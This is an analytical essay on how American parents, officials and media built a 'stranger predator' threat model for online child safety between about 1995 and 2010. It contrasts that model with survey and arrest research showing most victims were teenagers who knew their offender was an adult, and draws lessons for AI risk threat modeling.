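# Misjudged Threat Models in Early Internet Child Safety and Their Lessons for AI Risk

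## What a threat model is, and the setting of early online child safety

Between the mid-1990s and about 2010, most American teenagers went online, and parents, police, legislators and companies had to decide what to protect them from. They mostly focused on the danger of an adult stranger who poses as someone else, gets a child to reveal where she lives, and then abducts or assaults her. They designed laws, school lessons and public campaigns around this scenario. Researchers who studied arrests and surveyed young people in the same years mostly found other dangers, including harassment by other teenagers, abuse by people the child already knew, and adult men who courted teenagers without hiding that they were adults.

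People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) must also choose which dangers to guard against while the technology is new and the record of harm is short. Whether early online child safety holds any lesson for them depends on what exactly went wrong there. A useful term for describing that is "threat model", which comes from computer security.

### The five parts of a threat model

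A threat model is a working account of how a harm comes about, used to decide how to prevent it. EFF's *Threat model*, a glossary entry from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, explains that nobody can guard against every trick, so people should concentrate on who might want their data, what those people might want from it and how they might get it. A threat model that also includes the victim and the defense has five parts: who does the harm, to whom, by what route, by what method, and what safeguard stops it. The route is the opening through which the offender reaches the victim, such as a back door or a chatroom, and the method is what he does there, such as forcing the lock or lying about his age.

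The simplest example of a threat model is one for a house. EFF's *Your Security Plan* uses this example and lists burglars, roommates and guests as the possible adversaries. Here are two of them, alongside the idea of the online predator.

| Part | Burglar | Roommate | Stranger-predator model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the harm | A thief nobody in the house knows | Someone who lives there | An adult the child has never met |
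| To whom | The household, for its jewelry | The household, for its jewelry | A naive child |
| Route | The back door | The hallway | A chatroom or public profile |
| Method | Forces the lock while everyone is out | Walks into an open bedroom | Hides his age and intentions, then lures or tracks the child |
| Safeguard | A stronger lock | A safe, or another roommate | Keep personal details offline; parents supervise |

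The choice of safeguard depends on all the rows above it. A stronger lock helps against a burglar but not against a roommate who has a key, so a household that is wrong about the first row can spend its money carefully and still lose the jewelry.

The last column gives the portrayal that *Online “Predators” and Their Victims* (Wolak, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2008) pieced together from press coverage, along with the safety advice that went with it.

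Professional definitions of threat modeling usually assume an attacker. The entry for *threat modeling* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the "attack and defense sides" of a system. AI developers have adopted the same assumption. One developer, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes threat modeling as working out how "threat actors" could use an advanced model to produce a catastrophe. But some AI risks involve no clear threat actor, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). In child safety, too, a boy who forwards a classmate's nude picture to show off does her serious harm without planning to. It makes more sense for a child safety threat model to include people who cause harm through carelessness or thoughtlessness, even though the word "threat" suggests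 an attacker.

### Estimates, forecasts and panics

A threat model describes how a harm could happen, but it doesn't estimate how likely the harm is or how bad it would be, as a risk estimate does. EFF gives the example of a building that might collapse. The threat exists in both San Francisco and Stockholm, but the risk is far greater in San Francisco because it has earthquakes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) separates scenario building, which lays out the steps from a first event to the harm, from risk estimation, which then attaches a likelihood and a severity to each step. Usage varies, since NIST classes threat modeling as a form of risk assessment. The distinction is still worth keeping, because it is possible to describe a threat in vivid detail without ever estimating its risk.

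A forecast also differs from a threat model. It is a claim about what will happen by some date, for example that burglaries on a street will double next year, so people can check it when that date arrives. A threat model is harder to disprove. If no burglar ever gets in, perhaps there were no burglars, or perhaps the lock was good. Similarly, anyone who believed in the online predator could credit the warnings for a low number of abductions, and only evidence about how offenders behave could show that they were wrong.

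A moral panic is a public reaction out of proportion to the evidence for a threat. *Social Network Sites* (boyd and Ellison, 2008) applies the phrase to the alarm about sexual predators that followed the 2005 sale of MySpace, then a leading social network. Calling a reaction a moral panic means comparing it with an estimate of the risk, so the claim needs numbers too. Whether the public overreacts is also a poor guide to whether the underlying threat model is accurate, since people can panic over a crime they understand correctly.

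The stranger-predator model had some basis in real cases. In at least one widely reported case, cited by Wolak and colleagues, an offender murdered a 13-year-old girl after a first contact online, and abductions did occur, though very rarely. But a threat model can describe real cases accurately and still miss most of the harm. Suppose a town has a hundred thefts from homes in a year. Strangers broke down a door in five of them, and the thief had a key in sixty. A film about the five could be accurate in every scene, but if the town responded by fitting stronger doors, it would prevent five thefts at most. The Threat Modeling Manifesto calls this mistake the "Tendency to Overfocus" and recommends drawing up several models of the same system because no single view is ideal.

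Counting cases does not settle the matter either. Five murders would rightly worry a town more than sixty missing necklaces, and EFF notes that many people find certain threats unacceptable at any likelihood. Someone who put the abductor first may have believed that abductors were common, or may have judged abduction so terrible that its rarity did not matter. Evidence that abductors were rare refutes the first reason but not the second. Someone who holds the second must still show that the chosen safeguards would stop an abductor and would not crowd out protection against other threats.

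### From chatrooms to MySpace and Facebook

Home internet use spread quickly in the United States from the late 1990s, and more children could be reached online as a result. In 1997, when the government first asked households about the internet, 18.0% used it at home, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010). The share rose to 41.5% in 2000, 54.7% in 2003 and 68.7% in 2009. Teenage use was higher. The Pew Research Center's *Teenage Life Online* (2001) reported that about 17 million Americans aged 12 to 17 were online, or 73% of the age group, though that figure counts people rather than households.

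Many of these early users spent time in chatrooms, where anyone present could type to everyone else, usually under a made-up name. Talking to strangers was much of the point. In the first national study of arrests, which covered the year from July 2000, most of the offenders had met their victims in chatrooms.

On social network sites, by contrast, users made a profile, listed friends, and looked through their friends' lists. boyd and Ellison date the first recognizable one, SixDegrees, to 1997. It closed in 2000, partly because most people's friends were not online yet and most users had no interest in meeting strangers. MySpace opened in 2003. Many teenagers joined in 2004, and the company changed its rules to admit minors. Few outsiders noticed until July 2005, when News Corporation bought the site for $580 million and the press began covering it. Facebook began at Harvard in early 2004,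 admitted high school students from September 2005, and later opened to everyone. By the end of 2006, 55% of online 12- to 17-year-olds used social network sites, and 91% of those teenagers used them to connect with friends.

A threat model written for 1999 could be badly out of date by 2006 even if no one had made a mistake in writing it. Chatrooms had put children among strangers, while MySpace mostly put them among people from school, who could be unpleasant in ways that warnings about strangers did not cover.

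### The institutions

Child advocates including John and Revé Walsh, whose six-year-old son was abducted and murdered in 1981, founded the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in 1984. It is a private nonprofit, but according to NCMEC's *About Us*, federal grants help pay for some of its work, including the national clearinghouse on missing children and the CyberTipline, which has taken reports of online sexual exploitation since 1998. NCMEC has not focused only on strangers. The publisher's summary of *Child Molesters*, NCMEC's manual for investigators, criticizes continuing calls for the public to think only of "stranger danger" and turns attention to offenders who are acquaintances of the child.

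State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of the fifty states. Voters elect most of them. They can sue companies on behalf of their residents, which gave them considerable leverage when they began confronting MySpace in 2006.

Most of the research came from the University of New Hampshire. The *Technology/Internet Victimization* page of its Crimes against Children Research Center lists national surveys of young internet users from 2000, 2005 and 2010, along with studies of cases that police and prosecutors handled. This work is hard to dismiss as the product of people hostile to child protection, because Congress paid for the first survey through a grant to NCMEC, and NCMEC and the Justice Department funded the second survey and the first arrest study. But much of the evidence against the stranger-predator model comes from a handful of colleagues using related methods, so a flaw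 in those methods would affect a lot of it.

### Kinds of offender, and the trouble with "stranger"

Researchers classify offenders by both their relationship to the child and their age. Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2022) did this in *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US*, which surveyed 2,639 Americans aged 18 to 28 about sexual abuse involving technology before they turned 18.

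Offenders can be classified by their relationship to the child and by age. An offline-known offender is someone the child knows in person, whether a boyfriend or girlfriend, a friend, a relative or an acquaintance. An online-only acquaintance is someone the child knows only through the internet. An offender is unidentified if the respondent did not know who it was or did not answer. Peers are under 18 and adults are 18 or over. For example, a classmate is an offline-known peer, a coach is an offline-known adult, and a 15-year-old met in a game is an online-only peer. The stranger-predator model covers online-only adults and any unidentified offenders who are in fact adults the child has never met.

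Some of these labels need care. "Adult" includes both the 19-year-old boyfriend of a 17-year-old and a man of 45, which is why Finkelhor and colleagues split adults again at 26. They also warn against presuming that "unidentified" offenders are adults or strangers, since acquaintances and other young people also have motives to hide who they are. About three quarters of the episodes of unwanted sexual questions and requests involved unidentified offenders, so counting them all as adult strangers could greatly overstate how many adult strangers were involved.

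An internet-initiated sex crime is one in which the offender and victim first met online. A coach who sends sexual texts to a girl on his team has used technology to commit a crime, but the crime is not internet-initiated.

The word "stranger" fits none of this well. Suppose a 14-year-old has chatted every night for six weeks with a 31-year-old man she met in a chatroom. A safety leaflet would call him a stranger. Wolak and colleagues would call him "unknown" because she does not know him in person, and in the later survey he would be an online-only acquaintance. She may well call him her boyfriend. *Internet-initiated sex crimes against minors* (Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell, 2004) analyzed arrest cases in which half of the victims were described as in love with the offender or close to him. Those descriptions came from police investigators rather than from the victims, so the exact share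 is uncertain. After hearing Wolak present the findings, Collier (2004) concluded in *Rethinking ‘stranger danger’* that "stranger danger" was the wrong warning for teenagers in online chat, because young victims did not think of these men as strangers.

*Online-Initiated Contact and Child Sexual Abuse Severity* (Aslan, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in forensic records from Turkey. It reviewed 1,511 children whom prosecutors and police had referred to one center in 2017 and 2018 over suspected sexual abuse. In the 91 cases where first contact was online, 81.3% of the children described the offender as a friend or boyfriend and only 7.7% as a stranger. Where first contact was face to face, 25.4% described the offender as a stranger. Even so, penetrative abuse was more common in the online-initiated cases (54.9% against 26.9%). Aslan and colleagues read the children's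 descriptions as a sign of grooming, in which an offender builds trust in order to abuse. The sample consists of referrals, without court outcomes, and the online group is small, but a difference that large in the children's descriptions is unlikely to be peculiar to one center.

The word "stranger" also covers too much harmless contact. In 2001 Pew Research Center found that 60% of online teenagers had received an email or instant message from a complete stranger and that 63% of those had replied, or nearly four in ten of all online teenagers. A few years later, Government Technology reported that 31% of teenagers on social networks had "friends" there whom they had never met in person. Most such contact led to nothing, so a rule against talking to strangers forbade something that millions of teenagers did without harm. Children also stopped applying the rule at about the point where a conversation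 became dangerous, because they no longer thought of the other person as a stranger.

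## How the stranger predator became the standard threat

In the early 1980s, a campaign about kidnapping taught American parents to fear strangers, years before most of them had a computer at home. When their children started visiting chatrooms, the warning spread to the internet. Reporters, advocates and officials put the stranger-predator model together over about twenty years. Most people saw it as one frightening picture, but it contains several claims, each of which can be true or false separately.

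### Five claims in one picture

| Claim | Advice that follows | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The victims are young, naive children | Warn small children and supervise them closely | Most victims are teenagers |
| Offenders hide their age and what they want | Teach children that the "teenager" in a chatroom may be a man of 40 | Victims know they are talking to an adult who wants sex |
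| Details that children post lead offenders to them | Never post a name, school or photograph | Offenders meet victims by chatting with them, and posting alone adds little risk |
| The contact ends in abduction or violence | Treat every meeting as a possible kidnapping | Victims go to meetings willingly, and go back |
| The internet has created a new kind of crime | Set up special police units, laws and lessons | The same offenses were common before the internet and still happen mostly without it |

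All five claims appear in the press coverage that Wolak and colleagues reviewed, though few people made all five at once. Federal prosecutors came close in 2007. According to a news report that Wolak and colleagues quote, the prosecutors warned that posting personal information online could lead to abductions, and federal agents said that predators often used MySpace and Facebook as "victim directories."

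If some offenders did abduct children but found them through weeks of chatting, leaving the school's name off a profile would protect almost nobody. The claim that the crime is new affects budgets more than it affects any particular child, because a new crime seems to call for new police units and new laws.

### The missing-children campaigns

Americans had long worried about harm to children, but the sociologist Joel Best argues in *Threatened Children* (1990) that reformers had come to see children mainly as victims of deviant adults. His example is the missing-children campaign that officials and parents launched in the early 1980s. In *Rhetoric in Claims-Making* (1994), Best recounts that photographs of missing children appeared on milk cartons, grocery bags and billboards, while toy stores and fast-food restaurants gave out tips on preventing abduction.

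Campaigners said that strangers kidnapped as many as 50,000 children a year. The Los Angeles Times, in *Hysteria Inflates Estimates of Missing Children* (1985), compared that figure with the available records. The FBI had 67 cases of kidnapping by strangers for 1984, and NCMEC had firm records of 142. Child Find, a missing-children group that had once supported the 50,000 estimate, now put the number below 600. An FBI spokesman pointed out that more than 50,000 American soldiers had died in Vietnam and almost everyone knew one of them, and asked how many people knew a child abducted by a stranger. Diana Griego, a reporter at the Denver Post, telephoned the FBI and several private groups and found nobody who could back up the numbers, according to Time's *Old-Fashioned Pickax Journalism*. The Post won a Pulitzer Prize.

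The high figures arose partly because almost no research existed, so reporters and politicians treated activists as experts, and the activists' estimates of stranger abductions ran from 4,000 to 50,000 a year, according to the Center on Juvenile and Criminal Justice. Some groups also made an arithmetical mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times. They multiplied the 27,489 reports of missing juveniles entered in the FBI's computer in one month by twelve, without subtracting the 27,520 cases that police cleared that month.

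The number of child abductions depends on what counts as one. Best, in *Dark Figures and Child Victims* (1989), puts the gravest cases, in which the child died or was gone for a long time, at possibly 200 to 600 a year. The first national study, sponsored by the Justice Department's juvenile-justice office (OJJDP), found 3,200 to 4,600 abductions by nonfamily members in police reports for 1988, most of them short and two-thirds involving sexual assault. It also found as many as 114,600 attempts. These findings are compatible because they count different things. A man who drags a girl into a car for an hour commits a terrible crime, but it differs from the long disappearances publicized on milk cartons. Almost any figure in a range this wide sounds plausible if nobody says what it counts.

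James Wootton, a senior official in the same Justice Department office, agreed in 1985 that many of the figures were inflated, but he said the publicity had made people aware that children were at risk. He worried only that it might go too far and leave children unable to trust adults.

### The cyberporn scare

The first major alarm about children and the internet was about pornography. In the summer of 1995 Time magazine put "cyberporn" on its cover, drawing on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Time reported that 83.5% of the images in certain Usenet newsgroups, which were public discussion boards where people also stored files, were pornographic. Most retellings applied the figure to all online images. Even Technology Liberation Front's *Technopanics and the Great Social Networking Scare* (2008), which calls the study bogus, makes this mistake.

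Scholars discredited Rimm's work almost at once. The scare does not fully explain the law that followed, the Communications Decency Act. The Senate voted for a ban on "indecent" online material in June 1995, before the article appeared, and Congress passed the final Act in February 1996, long after the critics had made their case. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in 1997.

The media scholar Alice Marwick, in *To Catch a Predator?* (2008), calls this episode and the later alarm over MySpace "technopanics." Thierer's *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) quotes a passage in which a technopanic concerns a new medium, treats young people's use of it as a sickness, and leads to attempts to control either the young people or the companies. Marwick compared press articles with the Congressional Record for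 both episodes and concluded that media-fueled panic led directly to the legislation. The timing in 1995 suggests a looser link, in which coverage gave momentum to politicians who were already acting. Marwick's study is good evidence of how people talked about the harms but much weaker evidence of whether they were wrong, because she says she is not mainly concerned with how common the harms were.

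The worry about cyberporn in 1995 was over what children might see online. People who accepted then that the internet was dangerous for children needed little persuading later that predators might reach children through MySpace.

### "To Catch a Predator"

The NBC newsmagazine *Dateline* put the stranger predator on television in its series "To Catch a Predator," which began in November 2004. Volunteers from a private group called Perverted Justice posed as minors in chatrooms. Men who came to meet them at a rented house found a reporter, Chris Hansen, with hidden cameras and a copy of the chat. From the third program onward, police waited outside. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Shame Game* (2007) reports that the first house drew 18 men in two and a half days and the third drew 51 in three. It also reports that, by the program's own count, the series had caught 238 men by the start of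 2007, of whom 36 had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. The series regularly drew more viewers than NBC's other prime-time programs, and Hansen testified before a congressional subcommittee, whose members praised him.

These men did come to a house to meet a child, but a sting measures how many men respond to a decoy and gives little evidence of how often anyone approaches an actual child. Radford (2006), in *Predator Panic*, pointed out that the volunteers often worked in unmoderated chatrooms that attracted people looking for casual sex and where few children spent time. By Hansen's own calculation, fewer than one in ten of the men had a criminal record.

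The footage also fitted the stranger-predator model badly. In one chat that Columbia Journalism Review reprints, a 20-year-old says he feels odd because the girl is so much younger, and the decoy reassures him. Nancy Willard, in *Sex and the Internet*, a 2007 article for teachers, noted that every case on the program involved a meeting with an apparently willing teenager. Viewers saw men openly arranging sex with someone who seemed to agree to it, which is a serious crime when that person is 13. But they also heard about Polly Klaas, a 12-year-old whom a stranger took from her bedroom and murdered in 1993, in a case that had nothing to do with the internet.

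A sting in Murphy, Texas, in November 2006 led to the end of the series. Louis Conradt, a prosecutor from a neighboring county, had exchanged explicit messages with a decoy but never went to the sting house. When police went to his home to arrest him, with a *Dateline* crew on the scene, he shot himself. According to Reason (2007), prosecutors later dropped the charges against all 24 other men because the volunteers' involvement had made the chat logs useless in court. NBC aired the last segment in late 2007. In The Marshall Project's *The Return of To Catch a Predator* (2017), Hansen still defended his methods as transparent.

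### Fifty thousand predators

The most quoted number of the period came from the same series, *To Catch A Predator*. In the first program, Hansen (2004) said that a predator approaches one in five children online, which misdescribed a survey of unwanted sexual remarks from people of any age. In the second, Hansen (2005) said that law enforcement officials, whom he did not name, estimated that 50,000 predators were online at any given moment.

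On April 20, 2006, US Attorney General Alberto Gonzales repeated the figure of 50,000 online predators to NCMEC's staff and credited it to *Dateline* (*Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the National Center*). Four weeks later he opened his announcement of Project Safe Childhood, a national program against online exploitation, with the same figure, but this time he said only "It has been estimated" (*Prepared Remarks at the Project Safe Childhood Implementation Launch*, 2006). The Washington Times (2006) reported that the attorney general said 50,000 predators were on the internet, and did not mention that this was an estimate. The figure had begun about six months earlier as an unnamed official's guess.

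When Legal Times, a Washington legal newspaper, then asked where the number came from, spokespeople for the FBI, NCMEC and the University of New Hampshire researchers all said they knew of no research behind it (*A Goldilocks Number*, 2006). Gonzales's press secretary attributed it to *Dateline*. Hansen in turn attributed it to law enforcement, where he said it was widely used, though he could not say by whom. He also said that Ken Lanning, a retired FBI agent who advised *Dateline*, had confirmed it, but Lanning said he had no idea where it came from and that it could have been a wild guess.

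Lanning recognized the number. In the early 1980s people had used it for children kidnapped by strangers. In the late 1980s it reappeared as the number of people satanic cults supposedly sacrificed each year, when the whole country had 20,000 to 23,000 murders a year. He called it a Goldilocks number, neither too small nor too large.

In *Prime Number*, Brooke Gladstone, a host of the radio program On the Media, said Lanning told her that he could neither confirm nor refute the 50,000 figure but found it fairly reasonable. Hansen recalled him saying that it might even be a very low estimate, depending on how one defined a predator. That may well be true, since the count could easily pass 50,000 if "predator" includes every adult who looks at illegal images or flirts with a 16-year-old. But such a count would not measure how many men were trying to lure and abduct children, which is what listeners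 took the figure to mean.

Hansen stopped using the number after his first two programs, and *Dateline* had disowned it by January 2007, but the claim continued without it. In a memo to federal prosecutors that March, *Project Safe Childhood PSA Launch*, Gonzales (2007) wrote that by one estimate "thousands of predators are on the Internet prowling for children" at any given time. He had removed the number that reporters had challenged but kept the rest of the claim, still without naming the source of the estimate. Larger figures have appeared since. The White Hatter, a Canadian internet-safety group, looked into a claim that the FBI counts 500,000 predators online daily and found no official FBI report behind it. One source it found was a video in which a speaker says that police can see over 500,000 internet addresses trading child abuse images worldwide.

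### MySpace and "Think Before You Post"

In early 2006, Connecticut police investigated whether as many as seven teenage girls had had sexual encounters with men they met on MySpace. NetFamilyNews, the site that Collier edits, calls this story the tipping point. MySpace's parent company hired a former federal prosecutor as chief security officer, and state attorneys general began to act as watchdogs over social networks. NetFamilyNews says similar stories were rare afterward, and Marwick likewise traced the coverage to a small number of sensational cases. Collier also says the 2006 midterm election gave politicians a reason to take up the subject.

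The Justice Department's 2007 advertisements, made with NCMEC and the nonprofit Ad Council, advised teenage girls to "Think Before You Post." The memo suggested that prosecutors visit schools to talk about protecting personal information. The department was roughly right about the likely victims, since it addressed teenage girls rather than small children. But in its advice, the department assumed that offenders found girls through details the girls had posted, and it left out the conversations in which a girl might come to trust a 30-year-old man.

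Several people said publicly in 2006 that the alarm was out of proportion. danah boyd told Reuters that Americans had "a complete culture of fear." NetFamilyNews' *Predator panic* (2006) reported her remark on the day Gonzales launched Project Safe Childhood. The media scholar Henry Jenkins (2006), in *Four Ways to Kill MySpace*, wrote that children faced more risk from sexual predators at a church picnic or on a Boy Scout camping trip than on MySpace. Reason (2006) had traced the "one in five" figure to the survey it came from the day after Gonzales used it. These corrections were quick and mostly right, but they had little effect on the campaign.

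### How a threat model gets set

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described the general process in a 1999 article, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. An availability cascade starts when public talk makes an example easy to remember. People then find the danger more plausible and talk about it more, which makes the example still easier to remember. According to Kuran and Sunstein, some people take part because they know little about the subject and reasonably treat the apparent beliefs of others as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or join in, because they fear disapproval.

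The process starts with a vivid case, which need not match the remedy people later attach to it. In 2006 the sponsor of a national sex-offender bill invoked the abductions of Elizabeth Smart and Adam Walsh, the son of NCMEC's founders. Radford pointed out that neither abductor was a convicted sex offender, so the registries in the bill could not have stopped them.

Each program in NBC's series had the same plot, and the repetition made one kind of case seem typical. After several programs, a viewer would have seen more than a hundred men arrive at a house without learning how often this happened to real children.

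Then an official adopts the claim, which gives people more reason to believe it. A viewer might doubt a television program, but a newspaper reader could fairly assume that the attorney general had his own sources. The Wall Street Journal columnist Carl Bialik explained on Gladstone's program that a study picks up a number someone has credited to an agency, the press quotes the study, and officials quote the press, which makes the number official. Steve Ross, who taught journalism at Columbia University, recalled editors telling reporters to add a number because it builds credibility.

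An alarming number spreads more easily without its definition, which usually makes it less alarming. It also meets little resistance because, as Bialik observed, nobody wants to go on record saying that a danger to children is not a big problem. This is the second motive that Kuran and Sunstein described, though it fits politicians better than scholars, several of whom spoke up at once.

The last element is a remedy that someone can offer immediately. Best found that claims about social problems typically define and name a problem, estimate its size and end with a call for action. "Do not post your school's name" is easy to give as advice, fits on a poster and lets parents and schools feel that they have done something. Advice about how an affectionate older man wins over a lonely 14-year-old is much harder to give, since it requires adults to talk about sex. Willard noted that two leading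 internet-safety programs for middle schools did not use the word "sex".

A cascade, like a moral panic, can form around a true belief, so it helps to ask whether the people repeating the belief added evidence. Clearly nobody did for the 50,000 figure, since every speaker was relying on an earlier one. Some people did for the wider model, because police were arresting real offenders throughout and some of those repeating the warnings had worked on those cases.

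### The case for the people who set it

The people who promoted the model were responding to real crimes. Christina Long was 13 when a man she had met online killed her, and the FBI's *Protecting Our Future* (2006) reported that the bureau had helped take more than 6,000 child predators off the streets in ten years. Most of Gonzales's speech at NCMEC was about images of child sexual abuse, and the cases he described were real and dreadful.

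They also had very little evidence at first. Nobody had surveyed young people nationally about online victimization before 2000. An official in 1997 could see that adults were meeting children in chatrooms, but could not know how often, or what usually happened next. Applying the kidnapping warnings to the internet was an understandable guess, and waiting three years for a survey would have left some children without any protection. If the guess was wrong, children would miss some harmless conversations, but a child might die if officials did nothing. Some of the spending was also useful whichever threat model was right. The Justice Department planned to give more than $14 million in 2006 to regional task forces on internet crimes against children, and a trained investigator can pursue a coach or a stepfather as well as a stranger.

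This defense is strong for the late 1990s and gets weaker every year after that. By April 2006 the first national survey was almost six years old and the arrest study had been out for two years. NCMEC had helped pay for both, yet Gonzales cited a television program when he spoke to NCMEC's own staff. Even his own examples did not fit the stranger model. The one he described at most length, Operation Hamlet, involved an international ring of people who molested their own children and each other's. A duty to act early justifies a first guess, but the guess still has to be checked when evidence arrives.

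Willard wrote in 2007 that young people thought it was unsafe to tell adults about anything that went wrong online because adults were so frightened of the internet. If she was right, false alarms also made a girl in trouble with an older man less likely to ask her parents for help.

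## What arrest records showed about online offenders

In April 2006, Gonzales passed over the National Juvenile Online Victimization Study, the first national count of arrests for internet-related sex crimes against minors. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire interviewed the police who had investigated the cases. Their findings bear on all five claims in the stranger-predator model, at least for crimes that ended in an arrest.

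### How the researchers counted

Police statistics did not separate internet crimes from others, so Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor (2004) had to find the cases themselves for the *National Juvenile Online Victimization Study (N-JOV)*. They mailed a questionnaire to 2,574 state, county and local agencies, and two federal agencies also reported their cases. The sample included all 75 federally funded units that specialized in internet crimes against children, half of the agencies that had sent staff on training courses about these crimes, and a random 12% of the other 13,586 agencies. The specialists supplied enough cases to study, and the random sample gave small-town departments a chance to be included.

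Of the eligible agencies, 88% replied, and together with the federal agencies they reported 1,723 cases. The researchers kept only arrests made between July 1, 2000 and June 30, 2001, and took a sample where an agency had many cases without an identified victim. That left 796 cases. Investigators gave telephone interviews about 630 of them, but 18 were duplicates, which left 612. In 129 of these, the offender and the victim had first met online.

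To get national figures, the researchers gave more weight to cases from agencies they had sampled at lower rates. A case from the 12% group counted as roughly eight cases, while a case from a specialist unit counted as little more than one. *Internet Sex Crimes Against Minors* (Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor, 2003) estimated that police made 2,577 arrests in the year, give or take 300. About 935 were for possessing or trading images of child sexual abuse, and 644 were of people who had approached an undercover officer posing as a minor. The remaining 998 were for crimes against children whom the police had identified. In 508 of those, the offender had met the child online. In the other 490, the offender was a relative or someone the child already knew, and used the internet to carry out or extend the abuse.

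Even among internet crimes with a known victim, the stranger-predator model could apply to only about half of the arrests. That figure does not take into account how the offenders had behaved.

### Teenagers, and men who admitted to being adults

Wolak and colleagues reported in 2008 that 99% of the victims in internet-initiated cases were between 13 and 17. Nearly half were 13 or 14, and none was younger than 12. Victims of child sexual abuse in general span a much wider age range, and many are under 12. Younger children mostly did not use the internet to talk to people, and they had little interest in romance. The teenagers were also less naive about the internet than the warnings implied. By age 12 or 13, children could describe its dangers about as well as adults.

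Only 5% of the offenders posed as teenagers, but that figure leaves out men who admitted to being adults and lied about their age. *Online Predators* (Wolak, Evans and colleagues, 2013) describes a 24-year-old who told a 14-year-old girl that he was 19. It also reports that 21% of offenders in the first year of the study deceived victims about their sexual intentions. The 2008 article says offenders did so "rarely", which is too strong for one case in five. Still, most victims knew that they were talking to an adult who wanted sex, so a lesson about spotting adults who pose as teenagers would not have helped them.

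About 5% of the offenders, which would be roughly 25 arrests in the year, used threats or force, mostly in rape or attempted rape. No offender forced a victim to go away with him. About a quarter of the cases still began with a missing-person report, because the victim had run away to be with the offender or had lied to her parents about where she was, and those parents had good reason to fear an abduction.

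The study found no abductions in its sample of 129 cases. The 2013 summary counts brief abductions during sexual assaults in about 3% of the first year's cases, so the two publications seem to have defined abduction differently. The sample is also small. If 2% of these crimes had involved a child being carried off, a random sample of 129 would still contain no such case about 7% of the time. The study therefore shows that abduction was rare among these crimes but cannot show that it never happened.

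Of the victims who had sex with an offender in person, 73% met him for sex more than once. This is the figure that fits the model worst, because a victim of an ambush would be unlikely to go back.

### Why these were crimes

The teenagers could not legally consent to sex with these men, whatever they felt about them, so the men committed crimes. Each state sets its own age of consent, from 14 to 18, most commonly 16. Most states make exceptions for partners close in age, but the typical offender in the study was at least ten years older than the victim.

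The law has good reasons to prohibit sexual relationships between adults and young teenagers. An adult knows far more than a 14-year-old about sex and about how to get what he wants from a relationship. Wolak and colleagues add that these relationships usually developed without the knowledge of friends and relatives who might have warned the girl. According to the 2013 summary, the offender pressured the victim into unwanted sex or sexual acts in 16% of the cases that involved a meeting.

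A threat model that assumes violence could make these crimes harder to deal with. A girl who thinks a predator is someone who drags children into cars may not see that the man she loves is committing an offense, and she may be reluctant to tell a detective what happened if he expects to hear about force.

Boys made up a quarter of the victims, and the people who abused them were almost all male. In most of these cases there were clear signs that the boy was gay or unsure of his sexuality, such as having met the offender in a gay chatroom. Some of these boys faced hostility at home or at school and so had few other places to ask questions. The usual advice to tell a parent assumed that a boy could safely explain why he had been in that chatroom.

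### Posting details and talking to strangers

The arrest study could show how offenders met their victims but not which teenagers were most at risk, because it included no teenagers whom offenders had left alone. To study risk, the researchers used a 2005 national telephone survey of internet users aged 10 to 17. They focused on aggressive solicitations, in which someone approached a young person sexually and also contacted them offline or tried to.

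Posting personal information did not, by itself, predict aggressive solicitation. Talking about sex with unknown people did, and so did sending them personal information directly. The arrests help explain the difference, because offenders built up trust through conversation, raised the subject of sex and then arranged to meet. A man who found the name of a girl's school on her profile still needed her to answer him. Young people who kept online journals, which were often full of personal details, faced no extra risk of aggressive solicitation unless they also talked with people they did not know.

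Posting personal information was a weak sign of risk, partly because it was so common. In the survey, 56% of young people had posted something like a name, a school or a photograph. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 teenagers receive an aggressive solicitation and that all 40 had posted such details. Another 520 would have posted them without receiving one, so learning that a particular girl had posted her school's name would raise the estimate of her risk only from 4% to about 7%. By contrast, only 5% of the young people had talked about sex with someone they didn't know, so that behavior could identify a small group at much higher risk.

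This arithmetic alone does not rule out posting as a cause, since something almost everyone does can still be a necessary step in a crime. The stronger evidence is that the researchers found no link between posting and solicitation apart from a wider pattern of risky behavior. They counted nine behaviors, including being rude to people online, looking for pornography and adding unknown people to a contact list. Young people who had done four of the nine were 11 times as likely to report solicitation or harassment as those who had done none.

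The findings about conversation also have a weakness. An unwanted approach may itself begin with talk about sex, so the talk recorded in the survey could be part of the approach as well as a cause of it. Teenagers who talked this way were also more likely to be depressed or in trouble, and those with a history of abuse received more aggressive solicitations. Some of them might have been at similar risk without a computer. Wolak and colleagues call the literature slim and allow that some posts, such as pictures in underwear, might carry a risk that nobody had yet measured. That possibility justifies caution about some photographs, but it gives little support to a national campaign against posting the name of a school.

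### What 7% can show

Most internet-initiated sex crimes were statutory rape, meaning sex without force with someone too young to consent. This contradicts the fifth claim, that the internet had created a new kind of crime. Police made an estimated 6,594 arrests for statutory rape in 2000. In about the same period, they made some 500 arrests for internet-initiated sex crimes, 95% of which did not involve force. Those roughly 475 arrests equal 7.2% of the 6,594, and Wolak and colleagues put the share at approximately 7%. It is unclear whether the 6,594 already included the online cases. If it did not, the total was 7,069 and the share was 6.7%.

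The true share was probably a little lower. In about a quarter of the internet-initiated cases, the offender and victim never met in person, so the arrest was for a sexual conversation rather than statutory rape. Without those cases, the share is about 5.5%. Arrests for internet-initiated crimes equaled less than 1% of the roughly 65,000 arrests that year for all sexual assaults on minors.

If a prevention program had stopped every man who met a teenager online, police would still have made more than nine in ten of their arrests for statutory rape. The girls in those cases had met the man through family, work or the neighborhood, and lessons about older men and their promises would have been useful to them too.

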